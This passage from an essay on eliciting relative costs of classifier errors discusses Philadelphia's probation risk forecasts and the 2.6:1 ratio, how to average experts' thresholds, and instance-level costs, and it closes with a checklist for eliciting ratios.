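Since 2009, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department has used forecasts to decide how closely to supervise people, using methods from the statistician Richard Berk. Earlier work by Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, had forecast which people under supervision would commit homicide. According to a policy digest from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the department accepted more false positives than false negatives because it considered a death worse than unnecessary supervision. The forecasts correctly classified 43% of those who went on to commit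 a homicide and 93% of those who didn't. *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* (Berk, 2009) made a similar forecast that also covered homicide victims, and treated one false negative as being as bad as about 20 false positives.

Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe how the department's leaders chose a ratio for the forecasts it used daily. The forecasts sorted people into high, moderate and low risk. High risk meant that the model predicted a murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or sexual crime within two years. The researchers asked the leaders how much worse it was to put a future serious offender in a lower category than to supervise someone else as high risk, and they said it was 10 times worse.

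The model built with that ratio labelled far more people high risk than the department could supervise. After weeks of studying caseloads, the leaders had concluded that they could handle about 15% of cases in that category. The researchers built and discarded at least 30 models, and the leaders adjusted the ratio as they saw the results. In the version installed in 2011, the errors looked like this:

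| | Committed a serious offence | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast high risk | 7,112 | 11,700 |
| Forecast moderate or low risk | 4,468 | 96,655 |

The final cost ratio of 2.6 that Barnes and Hyatt give is the model's 11,700 false positives divided by its 4,468 false negatives, so it doesn't show how bad the leaders considered each error. An article for the National Institute of Justice nonetheless repeats that officials decided a false negative was 2.6 times as costly as a false positive. Anyone who considers a false negative between 1.6 and 21.6 times as bad as a false positive should prefer this model to labelling either nobody or everybody high risk. Leaders who still believed in 10:1 could have approved it because they didn't have the staff for a more sensitive one.

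So the leaders did revise their answer after seeing its consequences, but apparently because of limited staff and not because they had become less concerned about serious offences. It would have been clearer to keep the staffing limit separate from the cost ratio. A department that can closely supervise only 15% of cases should supervise the 15% with the highest risk, and it doesn't need a cost ratio to find them. The ratio is useful for deciding whether to hire more officers. If a department has settled on 2.6:1 to fit its current staffing, that ratio will be wrong when its budget changes.

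The original 10:1 may also have been too high because close supervision doesn't prevent every offence, which nobody raised with the leaders. The cost of a miss includes only the harm that the right decision would have prevented. If supervision prevented one serious offence in four, and the leaders had been comparing the whole harm of an offence with the burden of needless supervision, their ratio should have been at most 2.5:1. In 2012 a randomised trial of how best to supervise high-risk people was still under way, so the leaders could not have known what share of offences supervision prevented.

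### Whose costs should count

Barnes says in the National Institute of Justice article that balancing the errors is "not the job of the team's statisticians", because an agency's leaders live with the consequences. That is a good reason for statisticians not to decide, but other people live with the consequences too. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive mainly as a waste of the agency's resources. Someone who has to report to an officer more often than necessary would describe it differently, and so might the victim of an offence that closer supervision could have prevented.

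When experts disagree, the easiest first step is to check whether the disagreement affects which classifier they should choose. The new prostate model above is the better choice from 4:1 to 19:1, so urologists at opposite ends of that range can agree to adopt it. The next step is to check whether the experts disagree about facts. The tuberculosis doctors overestimated deaths from treatment about eightfold, and showing everyone the same death rates might resolve part of what looks like a disagreement about values.

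If the patient bears the harm of both errors, the hospital may not need a common ratio. It can show each patient an estimated risk and let them apply their own threshold. Tsalatsanis and colleagues use the doctor's regret in their example, although they note that patients can feel regret too. If a man's risk of cancer is 20%, their imaginary doctor with a 17% threshold recommends a biopsy and the one with a 46% threshold doesn't, regardless of what the man thinks of biopsies.

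Some classifiers need a single threshold for everyone, but the result of averaging the experts' answers depends on whether one averages thresholds or cost ratios. Among the clinicians who discussed ovarian surgery, thresholds ranged from 5%, which treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, to 40%, which treats it as 1.5 times as bad. Averaging those two thresholds gives 22.5%, or a ratio of 3.4:1. Averaging the two ratios gives 10.25:1, or a threshold of 8.9%. Averaging ratios assumes that both clinicians consider a false alarm equally bad, so the one who fears misses more has more influence. Averaging thresholds, as the group weighing of harms does, assumes that each clinician's two costs add up to the same total. Neither assumption follows from anything the clinicians said, so whoever is accountable for the classifier has to choose one and defend it.

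### Errors of the same kind that differ in harm

A different objection is that no single ratio can be right, because some misses are much worse than others. Suppose two classifiers raise the same number of false alarms, but the first misses ten slow-growing tumours and the second misses five aggressive ones. Under any single cost ratio, the second has the lower total cost. But if missing an aggressive tumour is four times as harmful as missing a slow-growing one, the first classifier's misses cause half as much harm in total.

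Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each case its own cost and measure the cost of a classifier's mistakes as a share of the total cost of all cases. One of their datasets contains online comments that several people had judged toxic or not. Misclassifying a comment that ten people all judged the same way costs about seven times as much as misclassifying one that split them six to four. A simple classifier got 5.3% of comments wrong, but those mistakes made up only 1.8% of the total cost, because most were on comments that people disagreed about.

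Votes measure how doubtful a case is, not how much harm a mistake would do. Doctors may disagree about a mole precisely because it is an unusual melanoma, and missing it could be fatal. The costs are also symmetrical: in the blood pressure data, where 130 is the cut-off for hypertension, missing a patient at 150 has the same cost as a false alarm for someone at 110, so somebody still has to say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

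Using more categories of error would describe the harms better, but each category requires another answer from people who already find it hard to give one ratio. For most purposes, a few categories would be a reasonable compromise. Philadelphia's early models singled out only murder and attempted murder, which left people who went on to commit rape or robbery in the lowest category. The department asked the researchers to move those offences into the highest category, but missing a future murderer then counted the same as missing a future robber. Setting separate costs for murder and other serious offences would have required one more question.

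Kang and Mussmann also used the costs to train classifiers, but the benefits were inconsistent. Elicited costs may therefore be more useful for choosing a classifier and setting its threshold than for training it.

People might notice differences in harm more easily if they saw actual cases, as Lopes de Souza and colleagues propose in their September 2026 paper on classifiers that can name several classes. They argue that abstract tables of proportions are hard for people who aren't experts in classification, so their procedure selects real examples on which two classifiers differ and asks which classifier the user prefers. No comparison in their experiments needed more than 12 examples, but a computer simulated the user, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work.

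The idea would be harder to apply to false positives and false negatives. To find out whether someone considers a false negative more or less than 20 times as bad as a false positive, an interviewer has to show them about 20 false positives for each false negative. Twelve examples are too few, since they can include at most 11 false positives alongside one false negative.

### Checks before using the answer

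The experiments with doctors, patients and jurors suggest several checks for anyone who elicits a ratio:

1. Describe what follows each error, and ask only about harm that the right decision would have avoided. Subjects in the metric elicitation test asked for this information.
2. Ask a few factual questions about the display before asking for preferences. Many people misread a standard confusion matrix, and plain labels help.
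3. Ask about extra false alarms per extra case found. The English GPs' question left it unclear whether to give an average.
4. Have each expert fill in a missing number as well as choose between completed options. The road safety experiment showed how far the two methods can disagree.
5. Start some experts from high numbers of false alarms and others from low ones. Screening experiments that offered higher ratios tended to produce higher estimates.
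6. Test the ratio on new choices close to it. For a ratio of 10:1, these might offer five and 20 extra false alarms per extra case. The random pairs in the first user test were too easy to show how large a subject's ratio was.
7. Repeat the questions some weeks later. One tuberculosis group changed its threshold within a single session.
8. Show the experts the errors their ratio would produce on local data, and record why they change it. In Philadelphia the reason was a staffing limit, which belonged in a separate constraint.
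9. Calculate the extra loss across whatever disagreement remains. If it is tiny, as it was between 16:1 and 33:1 with evenly spread risks, further questions are not worth the experts' time.
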